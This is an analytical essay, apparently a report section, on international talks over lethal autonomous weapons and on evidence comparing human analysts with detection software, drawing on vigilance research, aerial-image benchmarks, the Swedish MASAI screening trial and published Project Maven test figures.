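Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report after three years of work. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an essay by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, explains that the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing without intervention by the person operating it.

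According to a United Nations transcript, just before the group adopted the report, its chair distinguished between a particular formation that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves and a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. The attackers would seem to be choosing the targets themselves if they told a weapon to attack the forty trucks in one yard, but they would leave the selection to the machine if they told it to attack military trucks anywhere in the district.

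A platform that shows an officer possible targets would not ordinarily meet the description, because a person intervenes before anyone fires. But Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the final wording requires only that they operate together. Read literally, that wording might cover a network of sensors and software that can feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review the software as part of a weapon under Article 36 of the protocol, which obliges them to check whether new weapons are lawful. Sari doubts that the delegates decided whether they intended this.

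The paragraphs on the human role were among the hardest to agree on. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the delegates to put "human" before both nouns. With a day and a half left, the chair moved the disputed paragraphs to an informal evening session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week. The delegates settled on "control and human judgment", which does not specify who or what exercises the control.

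Governments read even that wording differently. Turkey stated for the record that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute, and asked for negotiations on a binding agreement.

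The November conference did not authorise such negotiations. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked them and that the talks would continue until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named the United States as well as Russia. The agreed text is therefore evidence of what governments could tolerate in September, but it is not binding.

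Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US forces in the war with Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written after a strike on a school in Minab, reported his remark alongside concerns that AI leaves less room for the judgment the law requires. The remark and the concerns could both be true, because an officer can make the final decision in a few seconds, based on a number that nobody has explained to her.

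### Accuracy

Much of the case for having a person decide is that machines make worse mistakes. The ICRC relies partly on this argument in its working paper, saying it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. This is a strong reason for caution if a system cannot recognise surrender, but the argument depends on what the system can recognise.

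The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, because they need not shoot out of fear, anger or self-preservation. Russia's delegation similarly argued at the UN that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Meerveld and colleagues made a similar case for decision support in a 2023 article, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. They wanted planners to compare the weaknesses of people and machines at every step of a military decision, not only at the moment of attack.

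If machines do become more accurate than people, the argument would favor relying on them. Suppose officers wrongly approve 6 of every 100 proposed targets and software would wrongly approve 3. Insisting on the officers' verdicts would lead to three more wrongful attacks per 100 proposed targets. A commander who had the better tool and ignored it might even be failing in the duty to verify targets.

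Defenders of human decisions can answer that an average doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. One faulty model might repeat the same mistake at hundreds of sites in a night, whereas officers' mistakes are more scattered. This is a serious worry about accuracy, but engineers could reduce it by testing the model in more conditions or running several different ones. It also applies only to questions with a checkable answer, so it doesn't cover whether deaths are excessive.

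### Accountability

A more accurate machine would still sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone ought to answer for those deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an attack by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmers did not choose the attack, the commander could not foresee it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN delegates that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument would hold even if machines halved the number of wrongful attacks, because it concerns the attacks that remain.

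Critics object that somebody can be accountable without deciding each attack. A law could hold a commander responsible for releasing a weapon he had not understood, or make the state pay for any harm its weapons caused. Having a person choose the target does not guarantee accountability either, and victims' families often find nobody to blame. The International Criminal Court can convict a commander of a disproportionate attack only if it finds he knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", and the reasonable commander standard excuses many honest mistakes.

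The objection defeats the claim that a person must approve every strike for anyone to be responsible. It works less well against the weaker demand that some identifiable person be able to give reasons for the attack. A state can pay compensation without anyone explaining why a commander thought the headquarters was worth three lives. Requiring an officer's approval may not provide reasons either. If the officer had ten seconds and no way to check the estimate, investigators would know who approved the strike but learn very little about why. She might also be blamed for a mistake that began with the software or with the superiors who set her pace.

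### Dignity

Others object to the way a machine kills, even if it kills the right person and somebody accepts responsibility. Their concern is that a person whom an algorithm matches to a pattern dies without anyone having considered whether he should, and cannot appeal to his killer for mercy. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator on unlawful killings, raised this in 2013. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In December, after the UN conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's law blog, renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

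The main difficulty for this argument is that if respect for human dignity requires someone to deliberate about each victim, it rules out most bombardment, with or without AI. The law permits an artillery crew to kill soldiers whom nobody has seen or considered individually. A civilian might also reasonably prefer a small risk of being killed by a machine to a larger risk of being killed by a frightened young soldier.

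A narrower claim still holds. An officer who orders artillery fire at least decides to use force against the people in a particular place, and no one makes that decision when a weapon searches a district for anyone matching a profile. But this does not quite justify the ICRC's distinction between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects, because a weapon that searches for tanks would also kill their crews without anyone making that decision.

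Additional Protocol I also refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers, so campaigners cite public opinion. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who rejected it on principle were not generally more hostile to the six uses as a whole, which included software that helps a person decide on lethal force. Whatever legal weight public conscience deserves, these results give campaigners a stronger argument against autonomous weapons than against software that ranks targets for an officer.

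## Image search outside the military: laboratory studies, benchmarks and medical screening

The law lets armies choose whether people or software search images, whatever decisions it reserves for commanders. Much of the best evidence on that choice comes from civilian research. Psychologists have measured how people watch and search since the 1940s, engineers score detection software on shared collections of overhead photographs, and Swedish radiologists have tested image-sorting software in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

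### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a clock face and report its occasional double steps. The test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

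Detection declined after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or stop the decline. Urging people to pay attention made no difference. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

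Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. In some experiments watchers became more reluctant to report doubtful signals, and in others they got worse at telling signals from the background. Some early investigators thought this depended on pace, and that the main problem was caution when events came slowly and poorer discrimination when they came fast. Klein and Feltmate add a simpler possibility, that the watcher has looked away or is thinking about something else. The remedy depends on the cause, since an army could tell cautious watchers to report more doubtful cases, but a daydreaming watcher probably needs a break.

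### Rare targets

Watching live drone video is a lot like Mackworth's task, while going through satellite stills is closer to the searches that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues studied in 2005. Their participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures had one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, X-rayed bags, mammograms and road hazards.

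Engineers and psychologists study search errors with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a searcher can tell targets from background (her sensitivity) and how much evidence she needs before reporting one (her criterion). Suppose pictures with a target produce evidence that averages three units higher than pictures without one, with a standard deviation of one unit in both. A searcher who sets her criterion at the midpoint misses 7 percent of targets and gives false alarms on 7 percent of empty pictures. If she raises it by one unit, she misses 31 percent of targets and gives false alarms on only 0.6 percent of empty pictures, though her sensitivity has not changed.

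Some of that caution is sensible. With F and M again the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and p the prevalence, she should report a target only when the evidence is more likely with a target present than without one by a factor of at least:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the factor is 1 at a prevalence of 50 percent and 99 at a prevalence of 1 percent. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the factor at 1 percent prevalence is also 1, and a searcher who has become reluctant to report targets is accepting too many misses to avoid false alarms. Unlike a searcher's threshold, an automated detector's stays where engineers set it, however many images it processes.

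*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell pictures with a target from those without did not reliably change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Image analysts rarely get such quick feedback, so many laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rare targets affect their work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias.

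Few of the pooled experiments put targets in less than 1 percent of images, and most put them in 2 to 5 percent. An analyst looking for hidden vehicles may go through thousands of empty images for each one that contains a vehicle, and nobody knows whether her miss rate would be 30 percent or much higher.

Changing the criterion might not be enough either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. That could be compatible with the pooled results, since someone who has stopped paying attention reports nothing, so her scores may look partly like those of a cautious searcher.

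Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several by Wolfe's group, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was giving searchers short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

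### How engineers train and score detectors

Engineers train a detector on thousands of overhead images in which people have drawn a box around each object. The detector proposes its own boxes, each with a confidence score, and the training program adjusts the detector so that its boxes better match the ones people drew. People take about 26 seconds to draw a box and one second to check a box that software has proposed, according to estimates cited in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026).

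Engineers then test the detector on images they kept out of training. They usually count a box as correct if it overlaps a box drawn by a person by at least 50 percent. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a car two metres wide, a box of the right size passes if it is no more than about 67 centimetres too far to one side, or about five pixels in a photograph at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. A stricter score averages the results for minimum overlaps from 50 to 95 percent.

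The main score reported for a detector is usually average precision. To calculate it, engineers lower the confidence threshold step by step, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, then average the precision over the levels of recall. An average precision of 80 percent therefore does not mean the detector finds 80 percent of the objects.

People draw the boxes that a benchmark treats as correct answers, so a detector's score measures its agreement with annotators who had time to work carefully. If the detector finds a truck that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a mistake. Most of these benchmarks do not test analysts, so the score cannot show whether the detector does better than a tired analyst with ten seconds per image.

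### Specialist detectors

Many engineers use DOTA, a public collection of overhead images with labelled planes, ships, vehicles and other objects. *YOLO26* (2025) reports average precision of 79 to 81 percent on DOTA for three sizes of a fast detector, using the usual threshold of 50 percent overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. The largest version reached 56.7 percent on the stricter score. The three smaller versions took 3 to 10 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports 78.7 percent for another detector.

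Those averages cover every type of object, and vehicles are among the hard ones. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) lists results for four earlier detectors on another image collection, DIOR-R. The detectors scored about 81 percent on tennis courts but only 43 to 52 percent on vehicles. A detector's average score can therefore overstate how well it finds vehicles, because the average includes easier objects that an army may not need to find.

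Unfamiliar terrain makes the task harder. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained four detectors on photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah at the same resolution. Average precision in Utah was 53 to 63 percent. The researchers then marked which Utah training images contained a car, without drawing boxes around the cars, and used an image generator to make labelled training images in the style of Utah. This raised average precision to 69 to 75 percent, so unfamiliarity had lowered the earlier scores considerably.

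Panev and colleagues looked for detectors' weak spots by testing three types on 5,453 artificial aerial photographs they had generated, with different scenes, seasons and weather. The detectors repeatedly did worst on urban and industrial scenes, and the pattern held for real photographs. Adding about 2,000 real images of a type of scene the detectors handled badly to much larger training sets raised average precision by up to 13 percent. An army that knows where it will fight could collect such images beforehand. The weakness is still worrying because a wrong detection is most likely to endanger civilians in cities.

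A detector's score on familiar images is also a poor guide to how much worse it will do on unfamiliar ones. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines on the ground, every detector did worse under changed conditions, but some declined far more than others. The detectors' design explained more of this difference than their size in parameters did. Changing the sensor can make the same model worse at one task and better at another. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), a model moved to a new satellite became much worse at detecting clouds and slightly better at mapping floods. Testers would have to check each task again after such a change.

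### General vision-language models

A specialist detector finds only the types of object in its training labels, so an analyst who needs to find a new kind of launcher might prefer a model that accepts a description in words. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five such models on 3,592 overhead images containing 86,558 objects. All five had been trained mainly on photographs taken from the ground. The best found 24.7 percent of the objects, and 31 percent of the boxes it drew were correct. Another found only 218 objects when its prompt listed all 80 possible types, but 2,650 when the prompt listed only the types present in each image. Analysts could not supply the second list, because they do not know what an image contains before searching it.

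Larger models that answer questions about images do better, though small objects have given them trouble. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people with multiple-choice questions about objects covering at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. On aerial images, people got 82.7 percent right, compared with 58.6 percent for the best model, InternVL3.5, and 56.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Guessing would have given 25 percent. People scored only 68 percent on counting. The human scores on the individual aerial tasks are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that they rest on as few as 25 questions per task.

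Newer models have since overtaken these. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 30 models on 35,491 questions about new drone photographs of vehicles. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 59.9 out of 100. Three models built for overhead imagery did worse than all 18 models built for robots, and the two whose scores appear in the main results got less than 10. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about 16 points between the lowest and highest flights, and by about 12 as the camera tilted from 30 degrees to straight down. No AI model scored above 27 on naming a vehicle's make and model from several views.

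GPT-6 Astra could probably score higher than 59.9, because Zhou and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. On one task, working out the drone's position from the target vehicle's point of view, more reasoning raised its score from 57 to 77. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

Radar images, which satellites can take through cloud and at night, were harder for the previous generation of AI models. In *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025), GPT-5 scored between 28 and 67 percent depending on the type of question, and Gemini 3 scored between 21 and 71 percent. Both did worse overall than a model trained for radar.

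Engineers can combine a general model with a specialist detector. In *RemoteAgent* (2026), a language model interprets the user's request and passes detection to a specialist tool. The system came within one point of the best specialist detector in the comparison and beat a leading general model by more than 21 points. For now, this looks like the better design for wide searches.

### Seventy thousand tiles

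Benchmarks say little about the workload a detector would create, which depends on how rare the target is. Cut an area of 700 square kilometres into 70,000 tiles, each 100 metres square, and let 50 of them hold a vehicle of the type the army wants. A detector with 90 percent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per tile would give these results:

| | Vehicle | No vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
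| Flagged | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 69,880 | 69,885 |

Precision is 45 out of 115, or 39 percent. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic for targets to be this rare. In the Utah test images that Fang and colleagues used, only one tile in 179 contained a small vehicle of any kind, and most of those vehicles were presumably private cars.

At ten seconds a tile, an analyst would need 194 hours to look at the whole area and 19 minutes to check the flagged tiles. If she searched everything and missed 30 percent, as people did in Wolfe's experiment, she would find 35 of the 50 vehicles. The software removes much of the rarity that makes people miss things, because vehicles are in 39 percent of the flagged tiles, compared with 0.07 percent of all tiles. If her miss rate fell to 7 percent as a result, she would find about 42 vehicles. She might not do that well, since the empty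 tiles that fool a detector may also fool her.

Engineers could lower the detector's threshold to catch some of the five vehicles she never sees. If that raised recall to 98 percent and the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the detector would find 49 vehicles and flag about 750 tiles, which would take her two hours to check. Precision would drop to 6.5 percent, but this setting is better if she has the two hours and missing a vehicle matters.

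### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening is also a search for something rare, and unlike military image search, it has been studied in a large randomised trial, MASAI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and radiologists read those scoring 1 to 9 once and those scoring 10 twice, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

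*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new method or to standard double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
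|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. Radiologists also did 44 percent less reading. If that figure refers to the number of readings, about 12 percent of the mammograms were read a second time.

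Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" because interval cancers fell by 12 percent, from 93 to 82. That difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to show that the new method was no more than 20 percent worse, and they did.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it may not mean that patients benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would raise it. Had interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74 to 78 percent. The Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had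 not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is strong evidence that software can direct scarce experts to the images that most need them. It is weaker evidence for letting software decide which images go unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study did not support replacing health-care professionals with AI. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

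### From the clinic to the battlefield

Military image analysts have the same limits of attention as radiologists, and the statistics of searching for rare targets are the same whether the target is a truck or a tumour. Software that sorts images should therefore help armies too, especially with images that nobody would otherwise examine. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy can try to defeat the software, for example by putting 50 vehicles under nets and setting out 200 decoys. If the nets cut recall in the 70,000 tiles from 90 to 60 percent, and the detector flags 90 percent of the decoys, it will mark 30 real vehicles, 180 decoys and 70 tiles that contain neither. Precision falls from 39 to 11 percent. Good decoys may also fool the analyst, so her check would remove fewer of these mistakes than of ordinary false alarms.

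A false alarm in screening also leads to further examination before any surgery. In targeting, positive identification and target validation should provide the same check. The trial does not show what happens if staff rush those steps or trust the software too much.

MASAI ran in unusually steady conditions, in one national screening programme with one type of image, whereas an army may change its software, sensors and location within months. Even in steady conditions, results may depend on the software version. When researchers in Norway compared two versions, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 percent. Both gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers.

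The Swedish researchers also followed the women for two years and so learned what they had missed. Armies seldom find out what they missed. An analyst could check a random sample of the 69,885 unflagged tiles, but with only five vehicles among them, a sample of 1,000 would have a 7 percent chance of including at least one. For a 90 percent chance, she would have to check nearly 26,000.

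## Military tests of target detection by analysts and software

In an exercise, unlike in a war, an army can know which targets a searcher missed because it placed them. The US 18th Airborne Corps has run such exercises since 2020 under the name Scarlet Dragon. They began as a tabletop exercise, according to the Pentagon. Soldiers use the Maven Smart System to practise the whole targeting cycle, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds at practice targets. Most of the publicly available figures comparing Maven with people come from this corps, which also helped to develop the system.

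### The 2021 test

Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI for targeting, described the best-known test at an online event in October 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reported his figures.

| Searcher | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 44% | not given |
| Analysts alone | about 85% | over 320 minutes |
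| Analysts directed by software | above 95% | about an hour |

In the third arrangement, the software marked places in 700 square kilometres of imagery, and an analyst checked those places instead of searching all the imagery herself.

The magazine called the first two scores "precision". O'Callaghan himself spoke more loosely, saying the combination exceeded 95 percent "in our capabilities to identify what to look for". He did not say how many targets, images or analysts the test involved.

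The scores cannot all be recall if the analyst looked only at the marks, because she could not then have found more than the software's 44 percent. Perhaps she searched the rest of the area as well. If she and the software missed vehicles independently of each other, their combined recall would be:

1 − (1 − 0.44) × (1 − 0.85) = 0.916

That is still below 95 percent. To reach it, the software would have had to find at least 10 of the 15 vehicles she missed, although it found fewer than half of all the vehicles. Precision is the more likely meaning, but precision alone does not show whether the software helped. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 real vehicles:

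| | Real vehicles reported | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 75 | 13 | 85% | 75% |
| Software A alone | 95 | 121 | 44% | 95% |
| Analyst checking software A | 95 | 4 | 96% | 95% |
| Software B alone | 44 | 56 | 44% | 44% |
| Analyst checking software B | 44 | 2 | 96% | 44% |

Both cases match the scores O'Callaghan gave. The analyst finds 20 more vehicles with software A than she would alone. With software B, she finds 31 fewer, and her reports look just as reliable. The army kept developing the system, so it presumably saw something closer to the first case, but the published numbers do not rule out the second.

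### Why a less accurate searcher can help

Most of Software A's marks are false, but it still helps the analyst find vehicles because it marks nearly all of them, and she can reject false marks far more easily than she could search 700 square kilometres.

It also helps if people and software make different mistakes. Early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and later ones mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An analyst would reject a flying school bus at a glance. But people overlook things that are plainly visible. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, describes an algorithm detecting someone hiding in bushes during a live American raid after every human screener had missed him. At the time, more than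 half of Maven's detections were wrong.

In another incident from the book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These stories show that weak software can catch a serious human mistake, but not how often it does. People are more likely to remember the software's successes than its failures.

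Saving time may also have made the analysts more accurate. If one analyst covered the 700 square kilometres in 320 minutes, she had about 27 seconds for each square kilometre. If she instead spent an hour on software A's 216 marks, she had almost 17 seconds for each mark. She would also see vehicles far more often, and the laboratory studies of rare targets found that people are less likely to miss targets that appear more often.

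Too many false marks would cancel these gains. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was deployed in support of Ukraine. At that rate, 700 square kilometres would contain 7,000 false marks. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 19 hours, longer than it would take to search the whole area by eye at the pace of the 2021 test. An army therefore needs to know a detector's false alarms per square kilometre as well as its precision.

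### Maven's scores from 2017 to 2024

Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported an accuracy of about 80 percent for Maven's first algorithm, a week into its combat trials in 2017. Accuracy was 44 percent in the 2021 test and about 60 percent in figures published in 2024. These differences probably don't show that Maven got much worse and then partly recovered, because the 2017 algorithm looked for people, vehicles and buildings in video from a small drone, while the later tests involved other images and objects. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, Kraus writes, although they later found some uses for it.

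Bloomberg published the 2024 figures, and other outlets have described them differently. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, wrote that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, or 30 percent in snow. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, applied the same scores to "objects" in general and gave Maven less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither article gave a score for analysts working with the software, although that score was the most interesting result in 2021.

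The analysts' score hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, while the software's rose by 16 points. If the two tests were alike, the software had improved considerably but still needed to improve further. But nobody has published enough about either test to show that they were alike.

The drop in snow is easier to believe, because other accounts describe the same weakness. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson says that Maven's software was poor at first in Ukraine because nobody had adapted it to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading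 for Kyiv as training material.

The corps seems to have handled this weakness sensibly. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. But this works only if somebody notices the errors, and the software's confidence scores may not reveal them. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. A confidence threshold would not have hidden those mistakes, because errors scored at 0.9 pass almost any setting.

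The 2024 scores are out of date. CSIS wrote that by 2026 the platform had "improved dramatically" by all accounts, but it gave no new detection score, and Livingstone was still using the 2024 numbers that March. Detectors in general have improved since those tests, so 60 percent is probably too low for Maven's current models in good conditions. But the Pentagon has had trouble adapting Maven's algorithms to run on drones, even after feeding them large amounts of data on Chinese ships. Manson says they sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded, partly because it is hard to fit the software to many kinds of drone. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate in wartime.

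### Twenty people and two thousand

In the most quoted staffing comparison about Maven, Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. That cell dealt with targets that had to be struck quickly.

She did not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time taken for each, or something else. She also cited no source for the comparison. Her paper is mainly about how officers and companies built the platform. She and her colleagues interviewed people involved and watched an exercise in June 2023. The project's partners had unusually good access, but they were not outside examiners. Her research centre formally collaborated with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps itself, which supplied data from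 the platform. The laboratory had also worked with Maven's first chief from 2018 on designs for such a platform.

Three later publications repeat the figure without adding evidence, so they all rest on the same unexplained sentence. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* changed the claim from matching performance to managing "the same workload". CSIS dates the achievement to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022 and cite only Probasco's earlier paper.

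The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, with real aircraft to protect and an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was running an exercise. Probasco does not list the jobs of the 2,000, so some of them may have done work that the exercise did not require. The count of 20 also leaves out the people who built and supported the software. At least 21 companies worked on the platform, and Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 images, all labeled by people.

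Much of the saving is probably real, because the platform does a lot of the routine work that staff used to do by hand. But a hundredfold saving in staff is much harder to accept without knowing what the two groups produced.

The comparison also does not cover the quality of decisions. Probasco does not report how many targets either cell wrongly approved or wrongly rejected. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as the corps's commander, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Split among 20 people, that is 50 decisions each per hour, or 72 seconds per decision. If five of them had to consider every target, for example an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer, a weaponeer and a commander, each would have about 14 seconds, which may be enough to reject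 a cloud but would not be enough to find out who owns the trucks in a yard.

### How much faster?

The corps's most dramatic claim concerns how fast it can digitally send a target's details from the people who find the target to the people who fire on it. Brigadier General John Cogbill told a conference that this took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in December 2020, and less than one minute by August 2024, according to MeriTalk (2024). The 743 minutes came from the first attempt with the new system, so the comparison measures how much the corps improved that system. It does not show how the system compares with experienced staff using the old methods.

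Army Times reported that that first target was an inflatable tank in the open on an army base in North Carolina. An algorithm found it in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile unit struck it. Nobody had to determine whether the tank was military or who lived nearby, the questions most likely to slow a real attack.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image work in 2022, said that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that large language models had made it five times faster again. CSIS traces these figures to Manson's book. GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with Manson, reported that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. *Point, click, destroy* describes the 5,000 as targets that America could "identify and hit". This is a different claim,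 because processing a target might mean only listing it for review. Neither account describes a test behind the numbers.

Multiplied together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times as fast. That is possible only if the software speeds up every slow step. Suppose a target takes ten hours: five to search images, three to read and write reports, and two for people to verify it and decide. If computer vision makes the search ten times as fast and language models make the paperwork five times as fast, the total becomes:

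5 ÷ 10 + 3 ÷ 5 + 2 = 3.1 hours

The whole process is then only about three times as fast, because people still take two hours to check and decide. To be fifty times as fast, it would have to take 12 minutes, including the checking and deciding. The hours are hypothetical, but the limit applies to any process with a step that software does not shorten.

An army can also handle more targets in a day, without spending less time on each, by working on several at once. O'Callaghan said the corps had moved from doing steps one after another to doing them in parallel, and had reconsidered people's roles as decisions got faster, according to Federal News Network. While a lawyer reviews one target, an analyst can check the next. This increases output until targets start to queue for legal review. After that, the army needs more lawyers or quicker reviews.

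There are signs that the reviews got quicker. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later began clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are enthusiastic about such systems, warn that officers may cross-check less because they assume the software has already done it. Claims of greater speed should therefore come with a count of mistakes, although one targeter's habit does not prove that the whole gain came from careless checking.

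### What the tests leave out

The meaning of the 2021 result could depend on the sample size. If each score is the share of test items a searcher got right, then in a test of 20 items, analysts alone would have got 17 right and analysts with software 19, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200 items, the scores would be 170 and 190, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. Software alone scored 44 percent, so far below the analysts' 85 percent that the difference is less likely to be luck, even with 20 items.

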